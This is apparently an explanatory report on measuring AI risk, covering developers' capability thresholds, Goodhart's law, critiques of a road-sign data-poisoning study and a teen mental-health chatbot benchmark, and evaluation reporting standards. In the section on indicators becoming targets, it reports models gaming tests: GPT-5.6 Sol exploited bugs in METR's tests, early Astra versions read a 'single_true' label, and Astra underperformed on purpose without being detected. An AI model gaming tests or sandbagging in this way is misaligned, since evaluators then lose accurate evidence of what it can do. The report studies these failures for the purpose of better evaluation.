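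Two findings from September 2026 show how differently developers can write a criterion:

| | Anthropic, on AI research | OpenAI, on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The company's own development process | The model, with suitable tools |
| Attribute | How much AI speeds up development | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without help |
| Measures | Internal measures of pace, comparisons with earlier models | Benchmarks, attacks under expert supervision, outside tests |
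| Criterion | A sustained twofold acceleration | Either of two conditions, both in words |
| Finding | Claude Opus 5.5: not reached | GPT-6 Astra: reached |

### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

Anthropic's criterion has a number in it, but the company can't simply read the result off its records, because it counts only acceleration that is "AI-attributable". To calculate that, it has to estimate how fast development would have gone without AI:

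$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{pace with AI}}{\text{pace without AI}}$$

Suppose a company's best models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20, but the company has also hired more researchers and bought more computers in the meantime. If the extra people and computers alone would have raised the pace to 15 points a year, AI has made development 1.33 times as fast. If they would have made no difference, AI has doubled the pace. Nobody can observe what the pace would have been without AI, so someone has to judge it. Someone also has to decide how long an acceleration must last to be "sustained".

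The share of the work that AI does cannot replace this estimate. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the pace would double. If researchers also spent time checking the AI's half, the pace would rise by less.

Anthropic has described the threshold in different ways. In July it concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The September finding for Opus 5.5 refers to a factor of two, which is better because it is easier to dispute. In both months the company also compared the new model with an earlier one and judged whether the new model could replace research scientists and engineers. Such comparisons are quick and often reasonable, since a model no more capable than one below the threshold is probably below it too. But Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Claude Mythos 5.1. A long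 series of models, each slightly better than the last, could pass a threshold without any one comparison looking alarming, a problem similar to practical drift in aviation.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects that the tests of autonomy are saturated (models already score near the maximum) and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, because Anthropic also collects other evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, it gave METR a confidential supplement with results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

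Outside checks haven't removed the need for judgement. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, asking whether AI had "dramatically" accelerated Anthropic's research or would now do so. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold, so its results are only indirect evidence on the twofold criterion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a much larger body of confidential evidence. Yet much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

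### OpenAI's Critical level

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when somebody gives it only a general goal. (A hardened system has extra defences against attack.)

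OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any advice. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

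In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had to decide whether these successes amounted to "many" systems and whether the targets were hardened enough. It could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell just short, and an outsider would have struggled to prove it wrong. Given the harm a wrong pass could cause, OpenAI's decision seems sensible.

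The criterion for safeguards is also qualitative, requiring them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but *Path to Astra* doesn't specify how low a rate would have blocked the release.

For biology, OpenAI does publish numerical thresholds, which it calls "indicative":

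| Test | Indicative threshold | Where the threshold comes from | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 36.4% | The 80th percentile of 12 experts | 63.5%, after adjusting for refusals |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Correlation of 0.60 | Advice from internal and external experts | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | R² of 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts | 0.40 |
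| Predicting which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Composite score of 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts | 0.45 |

The last three tests contribute to OpenAI's assessment of its Critical level in biology. OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for the protein and coronavirus tests are difficult to set and expects to change its methods as it learns more. With only 12 experts, the 36.4% threshold depends on how two or three people did, so it is less precise than it looks. Still, readers can see where each number came from and argue for a different one.

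### When an indicator becomes a target

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, the company could meet its 5% limit by blocking only the 12 requests that drew harmful replies. Its rate of harmful replies would fall to zero on the 400 requests but would hardly change on new ones.

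Indicators can fail this way even if everyone is honest. Suppose the company trains ten versions of its assistant, all with a true rate of 6%, and compares each version's measured rate with the 5% limit. If the results vary independently, there is a 93% chance that at least one version will pass. The team would then release that version in good faith.

A model can also meet the target in a way its testers didn't intend, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests. OpenAI retired a test that asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target. The instructions didn't say that only one would, but some early versions of Astra worked it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI also retired a DNA design test in which other models predicted how well each design would work, because a high score might come to mean only that Astra had learned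 to copy those models' mistakes.

Evaluators often use several indicators and keep changing the test items. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence of its ability than its perfect score on the original. In ExploitGym, another test of attacks, a model has to retrieve a hidden code from the target and a separate judge has to confirm that it used the intended flaw, so cheating on one check isn't enough to pass.

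This approach reduces the problem but creates others. When the items change, a lower score may only mean that the new items are harder, so testers also have to run an older model on them, as OpenAI did. Using more indicators also changes the error rates. If a safe product must pass five independent indicators and has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, it will fail 23% of the time. If the company can instead choose which indicator to rely on, a dangerous product has five chances to pass.

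New test items also don't help when the definition leaves out a kind of harm, or when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Developers may also prefer to stay below a dangerous-capability threshold. If crossing it brings stricter duties, a company has a reason to attribute faster progress to its new computers rather than its AI.

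### Criteria without numbers

OpenAI could have replaced "many hardened systems" with "at least ten", but it would have had trouble justifying ten rather than five or twenty. One flaw in a browser that billions of people use may matter more than flaws in ten obscure programs. A test that runs for 29 hours under expert supervision is also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so it can't produce a reliable success rate to compare with a limit. In such cases, a number can make a judgement look like a measurement and give developers an exact threshold to stay just below.

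When a criterion is stated in words, the people who benefit from a verdict can decide afterwards what the words meant. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what companies would do or to determine whether they had kept their promises. They object to thresholds without measurable conditions, but they accept that such conditions can be qualitative. For example, "The model breaks into the official release of a major browser without human advice" contains no number, but two experts who read the test records would probably agree on whether it happened.

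OpenAI's criterion would be easier to check if, before testing, the company published a list of the systems that count as hardened and named the person who decides borderline cases. Similarly, the chat assistant's company could add a rule to its 5% limit that a single reply with working instructions for a nerve agent blocks the release, and appoint an outside chemist to judge whether the instructions would work.

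## Two published cases followed through the whole chain

Two studies describe their measurements in enough detail for readers to redo the calculations. One rates the risk of an attack on a network that reads road signs. The other estimates how much harm chat assistants could do to teenagers in distress. Both contain arithmetic errors and raise harder questions about what their numbers mean.

### A road-sign reader with corrupted training data

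*RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) presents a Risk Measurement Framework for attacks on neural networks and tries it on a network that recognises German road signs. In the attack, somebody tampers with the training images so that the network later misreads signs. In a self-driving car, it might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The information need is how much damage such an attack can do and how little effort it takes. The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004:2016, an information security standard.

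The entity is a small network without any defences, because they wanted to find the greatest possible damage and the least possible effort. They corrupted half of the training images and recorded these values:

| "Attribute" | Original data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Attacker's knowledge | – | 10 steps |
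| Attacker's goal | – | 6 steps |
| Attack specificity (a chosen or a random wrong label) | – | 5 steps |
| Attack time | – | 1,037.23 seconds |
| Computational resources | – | 9% of the processor, 8,137.81 MB of graphics memory |

The top four rows describe the damage and the others describe the attacker's effort. In the terms of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, accuracy and F1 are measures, not attributes. The attribute they measure is something like "how reliably the network reads signs", which Schröder and Breier don't define further. As a result, confusing two similar speed limits lowers accuracy as much as missing a stop sign. The dataset sorts its signs into groups such as speed limits, danger signs and mandatory signs, so the researchers could have counted the worst confusions separately.

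It is also unclear which signs the network misread, because Schröder and Breier describe the two columns only as results for the original and the "poisoned" dataset. This kind of attack is most dangerous when the network fails only on signs that carry the attacker's mark, because tests on ordinary signs then reveal nothing. If the 6% accuracy applies to ordinary signs too, any developer who tested the network would notice and discard it. The network chooses between 43 labels and its average recall is 0.02, or about 1/43, so it may have given nearly every sign the same label.

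### The extent of damage

To get a single value for the damage, the researchers subtract each of the four scores from 1 and add the results:

$$(1-0.06)+(1-0.02)+(1-0.02)+(1-0.01)=3.89$$

But the paper reports 4.62, which is impossible with this formula, because four values between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. A fifth value of 0.73 would account for the difference, but the paper doesn't mention one. For the original data, the same formula gives 0.22, but the paper reports 0.1. Perhaps the software calculates something other than what the text describes, or somebody copied a number wrongly.

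Correcting the addition would not improve the measure much. All four scores come from the same table of true and predicted labels, so they are not functionally independent, and the total is close to four times the error rate (4 × 0.94 = 3.76). The formula also ignores how well the network worked before the attack. If an attack lowered all four of a poor network's scores from 0.60 to 0.50, the "extent of damage" would be 2.0, although 1.6 of that existed before the attack. Readers can learn nearly everything the total conveys from the fall in accuracy from 94% to 6%, which is in a unit they understand.

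### Why the attacker's effort stayed in pieces

Schröder and Breier also wanted a single value for the attacker's effort but concluded that they couldn't calculate one. They measure time in seconds, hardware use in percentages and megabytes, and steps in whole numbers, and they found no consistent way to put these on one scale. They add that the values depend on many related factors that are hard to quantify. They therefore report the extent of damage, the steps, the time and the hardware use separately.

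It was right not to merge time, graphics memory and steps into one number, because the total would depend on the units. Adding the values in seconds and megabytes gives about 9,205, of which 88% is graphics memory. If the same attack is recorded in minutes and gigabytes, the total is about 55, and steps become the largest part. Having to write down a measurement function probably helped, since it is hard to write one that adds seconds to megabytes without noticing the problem.

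The researchers did, however, add up the steps to get 21. They define a step as a sub-goal that the attacker must achieve, but sub-goals have no fixed size. One might be a decision that takes a minute, and another might be training a whole network. Splitting a large step in two makes the attack look harder. The count of 21 is correct, but an attack with 42 steps would not necessarily take twice the effort.

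The other two values also have problems. The 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) include the time for training the network, which its developer would have spent anyway, and the researchers give no time for a run without the attack. The hardware attribute is the minimum that an attacker needs, but the researchers measured what one desktop computer used. The 8,137.81 MB they report is nearly all of the 8 GB of memory that its graphics card normally has. Machine learning software often reserves most of a card's memory even when it needs less, so this figure may reflect the card's capacity more than the attack's requirements. None of the values seems to cover how hard it would be to get access to half of somebody else's training images, which could well be the hardest part.

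### A verdict without a threshold

Schröder and Breier rate the risk as "critical", the highest of three levels on a scale from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. A minor risk requires no action, and an attack is improbable. A major risk should be taken seriously and reduced with countermeasures, and a critical risk should be reduced as fast as possible.

These descriptions mostly cover what to do about a risk at each level. They don't specify how much damage, or how few steps, would put a risk there. Nothing therefore links the derived measures to the verdict, so the mistake in the addition could not have changed the result. A damage value of 4.62, 3.89 or 2 would fit "critical" equally well. The lowest level also depends on the probability of an attack, which the study did not measure. Effort has some bearing on that probability, but the researchers had no way to convert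 one into the other.

They acknowledge much of this. They write that, without comparable data, "it is not possible to present the risk in a plausible way". They mention running two attacks on the network but give results for only one, and they had no network with defences for comparison. They suggest that someone could build a risk matrix once researchers have measured more attacks. "Critical" is still a reasonable label for a road-sign reader that is wrong 94% of the time, but the accuracy figure and common sense are enough to reach that judgement.

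### Chat assistants and teenagers in distress

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark to illustrate the recommendations from their review of 210 others. It tests the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on mental-health scenarios involving US teenagers. The teenager describes the problem directly in some scenarios, but in others only hints at it, presents it as role-play, or reveals it over several messages.

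The attributes come from G-COMP, a scale that psychologists developed for rating therapists who work with young people. Its five dimensions are alliance building, positive expectancies, focusing treatment, instigating change, and responsiveness. A low score for alliance building, for example, indicates too little empathy or understanding. Using an established scale gives readers a definition to check. But its developers tested it on human therapists, so Wallach and colleagues' doubt about using human tests on machines applies here.

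For severity, Yu and colleagues use the four action levels of CANS-MH, a tool for assessing the needs of children with mental-health problems. Experts helped them turn the levels into weights:

$$(0,\,1,\,2,\,3)\mapsto(0,\,0.1,\,0.4,\,1)$$

One scenario at the top level therefore counts as much as ten at level 1, whereas with equal steps between the levels it would count as much as three. The weight depends on the teenager's situation, not on the reply, so the same clumsy answer counts for more when the teenager is in greater danger.

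A language model judged the replies and agreed with an expert on 77% of the 30 that both labelled. They disagreed mainly when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words. This is worrying because some of the scenarios consist of hints, and a judge that misses a teenager's hint may also fail to detect that the assistant missed it.

### From replies to burden

Yu and colleagues then estimate how many conversations of each kind take place every month. For model *m* and problem *c*, the exposure is

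$$E_{m,c}=N_{\text{MH}}\; f\;\pi_m\; q_c$$

*N*ₘₕ is the number of young people who use AI for mental-health advice, *f* is an assumed number of conversations per month, π is the share of teenagers whom the platform reaches, and *q* is how common the problem is. The potential-harm burden multiplies this exposure by the average seriousness of the model's shortcomings:

$$B_{m,c}=E_{m,c}\times\operatorname{mean}_{s}\big(\sigma_s\,\bar g_{m,s}\big)$$

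The mean runs over all scenarios *s* for the problem. Each scenario has a severity weight σ, and *ḡ* is the reply's average shortfall across the five dimensions. A model's burden is therefore high if many teenagers use it, its replies are poor, or both.

For suicide attempts that result in injury, the averages over three runs are:

| Model | Platform share | Replies below "Good" | Monthly interactions | Burden | Relative burden |
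|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 14× |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 7× |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1× |

Dividing the burden by the number of interactions gives 0.34 for GPT, 0.55 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude. The GPT model therefore has the lowest burden per interaction, even though its total burden is by far the largest, at 14 times that of the Claude model. The last column alone could mislead readers about how well each model handles these conversations.

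### What the columns count

If "monthly interactions" meant all conversations about the problem, they would be proportional to platform share, because the other factors in the exposure formula are the same for every model. GPT and Claude fit this pattern, with about 780 interactions per percentage point of share. Gemini, with a 10% share, should have about 7,800 interactions but has 14,000.

Neither the description of the benchmark nor the paper's appendices define the column. However, the numbers do fit if the column counts only conversations with a reply below "Good", and if Gemini's share was really 23%. Dividing the interactions by the below-"Good" rate then gives the total number of conversations:

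| Model | All conversations | Per percentage point of share | Burden per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 370,000 | 6,300 (at 59%) | 0.043 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 144,000 | 6,300 (at 23%) | 0.053 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 18,000 | 6,100 (at 3%) | 0.065 |

Two other things support this reading. First, Yu and colleagues use "interactions" to mean the inadequate ones in another result, on self-injury without suicidal intent. They estimate that 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations on the subject, or about 100,000 a month, get a reply that is inadequate at alliance building. Second, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), the survey they cite for platform reach, gives 23% for Gemini, so the 10% is probably a misprint. If the calculation had used 10%, Gemini's burden would be about three times Claude's, not seven.

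On this reading, GPT has about 20 times as many conversations as Claude and about two-thirds of the burden per conversation. Multiplying these gives roughly 13, which matches the reported 14 apart from rounding. So the ratio mostly reflects how many teenagers use ChatGPT. If both models had the same number of conversations, GPT's burden would be about a third lower than Claude's.

That doesn't establish that the GPT model is safer. Both models fell below "Good" equally often, and Yu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these figures. If each model had given 72 replies, for example, the difference between 12.5% and 9.7% would be nine inadequate replies versus seven.

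### Where the numbers of users come from

The surveys behind the exposure estimate don't quite measure what the formula needs. Faverio and Sidoti asked 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 which of six chatbots they ever use. Teenagers could name several, so the six percentages add up to 128%. Each percentage measures how many teenagers a chatbot reaches, so "platform share" is a misleading name. The percentages also don't reflect how often teenagers use each chatbot, so a teenager who tried Claude once counts as much as one who talks to ChatGPT every night.

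The percentages also have the wrong denominator. The formula starts with young people who already turn to AI for advice, but 59% is ChatGPT's reach among all teenagers, including the 36% who don't use chatbots. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025), 92% of teenagers who use chatbots use ChatGPT, 36% use Gemini and 5% use Claude. Using these figures would raise the exposure for all three models by more than half but would change the ratio between GPT and Claude only slightly. Rounding affects the ratio more, because a reported 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. The ratio of 14 could therefore be between about 12 and 17, even if every other number is exact.

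Yu and colleagues write that 5.4 million US teens have used AI for mental-health advice, which is probably too high. The figure comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and asked whether they had sought advice or help from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of those aged 18 to 21, 22.2% had. That is about 3.4 million people, which leaves only about 2 million users aged 12 to 17. The estimate for the older group is uncertain because it rests on 147 respondents.

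A newer survey of teenagers alone, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In it, 12% of US teens report getting emotional support from chatbots. That is about 2.6 million people aged 13 to 17, based on the population figures that McBain and colleagues use. Putting this number into the formula would roughly halve the estimate of 100,000 inadequate conversations about self-injury. The 14-fold ratio would stay the same because the number of users cancels out.

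McBain and colleagues also have no information on which AI people used or what kind of advice they wanted. The estimate therefore assumes that young people who seek advice choose their chatbot the same way other teenagers do, and that they talk about each problem as often as it occurs among teenagers. A girl who has hurt herself may talk to a chatbot about it every day or never mention it. Yu and colleagues call the results illustrative and write that they don't estimate the number of people harmed. Their paper's online repository contains sensitivity analyses for several of these assumptions.

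### Which question the burden answers

There is a good argument for including the number of users. A health official might be able to press only one company to improve its assistant. According to the table, making ChatGPT's replies 10% better would remove about 1,590 units of burden, while making Claude's replies perfect would remove 1,200. Total burden is the right measure for this official, because adjusting for the number of users would hide the larger reduction available from improving ChatGPT.

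For a parent deciding which assistant to allow at home, the burden per conversation is the better guide, if the difference between assistants is larger than chance would explain. The number of other teenagers who use an assistant is irrelevant to that decision. Yu and colleagues intend the burden to be used for setting priorities and making comparisons, which could cover both uses. They also attach it to model names, although much of it depends on the platforms. A new model released under the ChatGPT name would inherit most of the 14-fold difference before answering any users.

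### Where the chain helped and where it didn't

Readers can find these problems because both teams published their intermediate values. If Schröder and Breier had reported only that the risk was critical, readers could not have noticed that the extent of damage exceeds its maximum. With only the factor of 14 from Yu and colleagues, they could not have separated the quality of the replies from the popularity of the product, or traced the 10% to a survey that gives 23%.

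But writing the values down did not lead anyone to catch the mistakes before publication. The standards call for a measurement function, which both studies have, but not for a check on whether the function can produce the reported value or whether something other than the attribute could change the result. Even with correct arithmetic, the extent of damage would count one failure four times, and the burden would vary mostly with the number of users.

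The studies also leave out different parts of the chain. The road-sign study gives a verdict without a threshold to support it. The mental-health benchmark has neither, so its burden is a derived measure rather than an indicator under the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard. The benchmark's omission seems less harmful, because readers can still choose a criterion to suit their own question, whereas a word like "critical" suggests that somebody has already applied one.

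A standard is not to blame for an addition error and cannot guarantee careful work, but adding a few entries next to each measurement function would take little effort. One could give the lowest and highest possible values, which would have exposed the 4.62. Others could give the results for an undamaged system and for two products with equal numbers of users.

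## Reporting the results

Someone who reads "3% harmful replies" on a company's website can't tell from the figure which version of the assistant was tested, what counted as harmful or who graded the replies. How much a reader needs to know depends on what they want to do with the figure. A regulator has to interpret it, an outside laboratory may want to repeat the test, and a buyer will probably compare it with a rival's 2%.

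Without shared conventions, testers can confuse readers even when everyone acts in good faith. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports on AI tests, gives the example of 19th-century chemists. They had not agreed on atomic weights, so they published conflicting formulas for the same compounds until a congress in Karlsruhe set common standards.

"Attack success rate" has several meanings in AI testing. NIST's online catalogue of AI metrics has two entries with that name. In one, it is the share of cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to their identity or sensitive attributes. In the other, it is the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies. People who test chatbots usually mean the share of attacks that get a harmful reply.

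### Forms for specifying a measure

Standards bodies deal with this by describing what to record about each measure. ISO/IEC (2016) devote 38 of the 58 pages of standard 27004 to worked examples of security measures, and another page to an example in free text. ISO's standard 25020 has a three-page annex on documenting a quality measure. Its companion, 25021, has a separate format for a measure's elements, which are roughly base measures. Documenting elements separately saves work when one count appears in several measures, and makes it easier to notice when measures such as precision, recall and F1 come from the same counts.

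Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, applies the ISO 25000 format to a toxicity measure from HELM, a broad set of tests for language models. ISO's quality models have no characteristic called toxicity, so Trenta tentatively classifies the measure under functional correctness. That makes sense if it measures how well a model detects toxic text, but much less sense if it measures how often the model writes toxic text. The name "toxicity" fits both, so the form has to specify which attribute is being measured.

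Trenta also gives a formula for an overall quality score:

$$Q_s=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{M_{ij}}{B_{ij}}$$

Here *M*ᵢⱼ is the value of measure *j* for characteristic *i*, *B*ᵢⱼ is the best value on record for that measure, and *W*ᵢ is the weight of the characteristic. The formula works only for measures where higher is better. If the company entered its harmful-reply rate of 3% and the best rate on record was the rival's 2%, the company would score 1.5 and the rival 1, even though the company's product is worse. If the best rate on record was zero, the score would be undefined.

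The company could instead enter the share of requests without a harmful reply, which gives 97/98, or 0.99. If another product later reached 99.5%, the company's score would fall to 0.975 without any change to its assistant. A report that uses this formula therefore has to include the best values and the date they were looked up.

NIST's catalogue uses a much shorter form, with a name, a definition, the relevant qualities and stages of development, and references. It defines "compliance rate" as the "percentage of input prompts that a model complies with". If the assistant complied with 12 of the 400 harmful requests and 364 of the 400 harmless ones, its compliance rate would be 3% on the first set, 91% on the second and 47% on both together. A low rate is desirable only for the harmful requests, but the entry doesn't specify which kind of prompt to use.

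People are more likely to fill in a short form. NIST estimates that its guide to submitting a metric takes about half an hour. It publishes the reviewers' discussion and warns that listing a metric is not an endorsement.

### The company's form

A form for the running example needs more than NIST's catalogue entry, but it still fits on a page. All the details are invented:

| Field | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests |
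|---|---|---|
| Question | Are harmful replies rare enough for a public release? | How often does the assistant turn away people it should help? |
| Entity | March version, with its standing instructions, filter on, reasoning at the default setting | Same |
| Attribute | Share of replies with a correct and specific step towards physically injuring somebody | Share of harmless requests that the assistant declines to answer |
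| Test items | 400 single requests in English, 300 plain and 100 within a story | 400 single requests in English |
| Trials | One per request | One per request |
| Judge | Language model; a chemist confirmed the 12 flagged replies | Language model; nobody checked its labels |
| Base measures | 12 harmful replies, 400 requests | 36 refusals, 400 requests |
| Function | 12/400 | 36/400 |
| Result and 95% interval | 3% (1.7% to 5.2%) | 9% (6.6% to 12.2%) |
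| Result for an assistant that refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Criterion, set before the test | Measured rate of at most 5% | None |
| Indicator | Criterion met | None |
| Known limits | No long conversations; definition leaves out encouragement to self-harm; judge may have missed harmful replies among the other 388 | No long conversations; judge's errors unknown |
| Tester | The company | The company |

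The criterion uses the measured rate because the assistant would have failed if the upper end of the interval had to be at most 5%. The row for an assistant that refuses everything shows that the first column alone doesn't prove a product is good.

With this form, a regulator can interpret the 3%. An outside laboratory repeating the test also needs the requests, the judge's version and instructions, the assistant's settings and the date. A buyer comparing two products needs some information about the difference between them in addition to the two intervals.

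If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%. A model that answers 87 correctly may look better, but the two intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think it is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), uses an example of this kind.

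Checking whether the intervals overlap is only a rough guide, because it can miss a real difference. If the two models had answered 830 and 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, their 95% intervals would overlap slightly (80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%), but the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which excludes zero.

It is better to publish the interval for the difference, or the label for every request so readers can calculate the interval themselves. Matching the labels request by request also narrows the interval, as it did for the company and its rival.

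### What current guidance recommends

The most general American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated tests of language models and will be voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network's July guidance still linked to that draft, so NIST had probably not finished the document by then.

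The last part of NIST's draft AI 800-2 has three practices on analysis and reporting, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses in turn. Testers should analyse their results statistically and quantify the uncertainty. They should share details and data, and consider publishing results for single test items as well as totals. NIST describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Testers should also qualify their claims, for example by reporting that "the assistant gave harmful replies to 3% of 400 single requests in English" instead of calling it "97% safe".

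The Princeton researchers, whose group developed the reliability scores for AI agents, want NIST to go further. They recommend that testers report how much each task's result varies between runs, how much it changes when somebody rewords the instructions, and how severe the worst failures are. They also argue that agents can't be tested for safety without transcripts. An agent can finish a customer's booking correctly after skipping an identity check, and the final result won't show that it skipped the check.

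The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the most detailed advice on keeping records. Besides the model's version and settings, testers should record:

- whether the safeguards were on, and why;
- every change they made to the prompts while looking for the best performance, and its effect;
- how they combined repeated trials into one result;
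- the version of the test itself, numbered so that a reader can tell a bug fix from a redesign;
- the full logs of both the model and the judge.

The third item matters because the company's five-trial results met or missed the 5% limit depending on how it combined them.

The document covers capability tests that outside evaluators run using existing benchmarks. It excludes refusal and propensity tests, so it covers neither of the company's two measures. Most of its advice on records would still apply, but because it doesn't cover how to interpret results, an evaluator who followed all of it might still not know whether 3% was acceptable.

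*Preregistration*, which the document's glossary describes as good practice, would help with that. It means that evaluators write down their plans before they collect data, and review and approve draft reports before they get access to the model. The company could fill in its form with the results left blank and have somebody outside the project approve it. If a manager later changed the criterion from 5% to 6%, the change would be visible.

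The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, its Appendix 3 sets three requirements for model evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result has *internal validity* if it comes from the model's behaviour and not from a fault in the test. It has *external validity* if it also holds in real use. It has *reproducibility* if somebody who repeats the test in the same way gets a consistent answer. Different rows of the company's form bear on each:

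| Requirement | Evidence on the form | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The chemist's check of the 12 flagged replies | A check on a sample of the other 388 |
| External validity | The description of the test items and the known limits | A comparison with real conversations |
| Reproducibility | Version, settings, number of trials | A second run, preferably by somebody else |

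These requirements can conflict. Short, fixed requests make a test easier to repeat but less like the long conversations people have with an assistant. A company also can't fully control reproducibility if a provider changes the model without changing its name. The most a company can do is probably to report evidence on each requirement separately, so that a strong result on one doesn't hide a weak result on another.

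NIST is also working on the documents that accompany a model. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is an initial draft of what NIST calls a "zero draft", a text meant to give standards bodies a head start. It proposes templates for documenting datasets and models, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026). Completed templates could tell readers much of what they need to know about the entity and the test items. Each result would still need its own form, since one model can be given hundreds of tests.

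### Reporting on a particular hazard

General reporting guidance can't specify what a toxicologist or virologist would want to know about a test. In 2025 researchers proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision.

DualChem illustrates the need for such detail. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either legitimate or harmful work. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with a centre at NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%.

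It is hard to tell from these figures how worried to be. Scale wanted to study *uplift*, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A model that gets 67% of the answers right adds little if a beginner with a search engine would get 60%, but a lot if the beginner would get 5%. A report on uplift therefore needs a row for how people score without the model, which the company's form doesn't have.

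Scale also found that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Willingness to answer is a propensity, while accuracy is a capability, so a score that combined them would make it hard to tell whether a model with a safer result knew less chemistry or was more careful.

### A perfect score, field by field

The 100% that OpenAI's system card reports for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench is the worst possible result for a test of a dangerous capability. The company's form is a useful way to read it:

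| Field | What OpenAI's account supplies | What the score alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | GPT-6 Astra | Whether the product would do the same with its safeguards on |
| Attribute | Ability to exploit known flaws | Ability to find unknown ones |
| Test items | 41 flaws | How difficult they are for a human expert |
| Scoring rule | A working attack counts | Whether an attack through a different flaw should count |
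| Criterion | Two conditions for the Critical level, both in words | Which score would have been low enough |
| Known limits | Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training | How many successes depended on that |
| Tester | OpenAI | Whether an outside team would get the same result |

Readers can calculate the missing confidence interval from the 41 successes in 41 attempts. The Wilson interval is 91% to 100%. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because the interval treats the flaws as a random sample of similar ones and doesn't account for what Astra remembered from training.

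The score also depends on the scoring rule, because in one task Astra used a different flaw from the one it was given. Astra scores 40/41, or 98%, if the attribute being measured is the ability to exploit the assigned flaw, and 100% if it is the ability to break into the target. METR handled a larger difference of this kind by publishing GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three scoring rules.

The most important missing information is the criterion. No ExploitBench score could by itself establish whether either of OpenAI's two conditions was met, because both require much more than attacks on known flaws. OpenAI also relied on other evidence, but a reader who saw only the 100% could easily think OpenAI had based its decision on that score alone.

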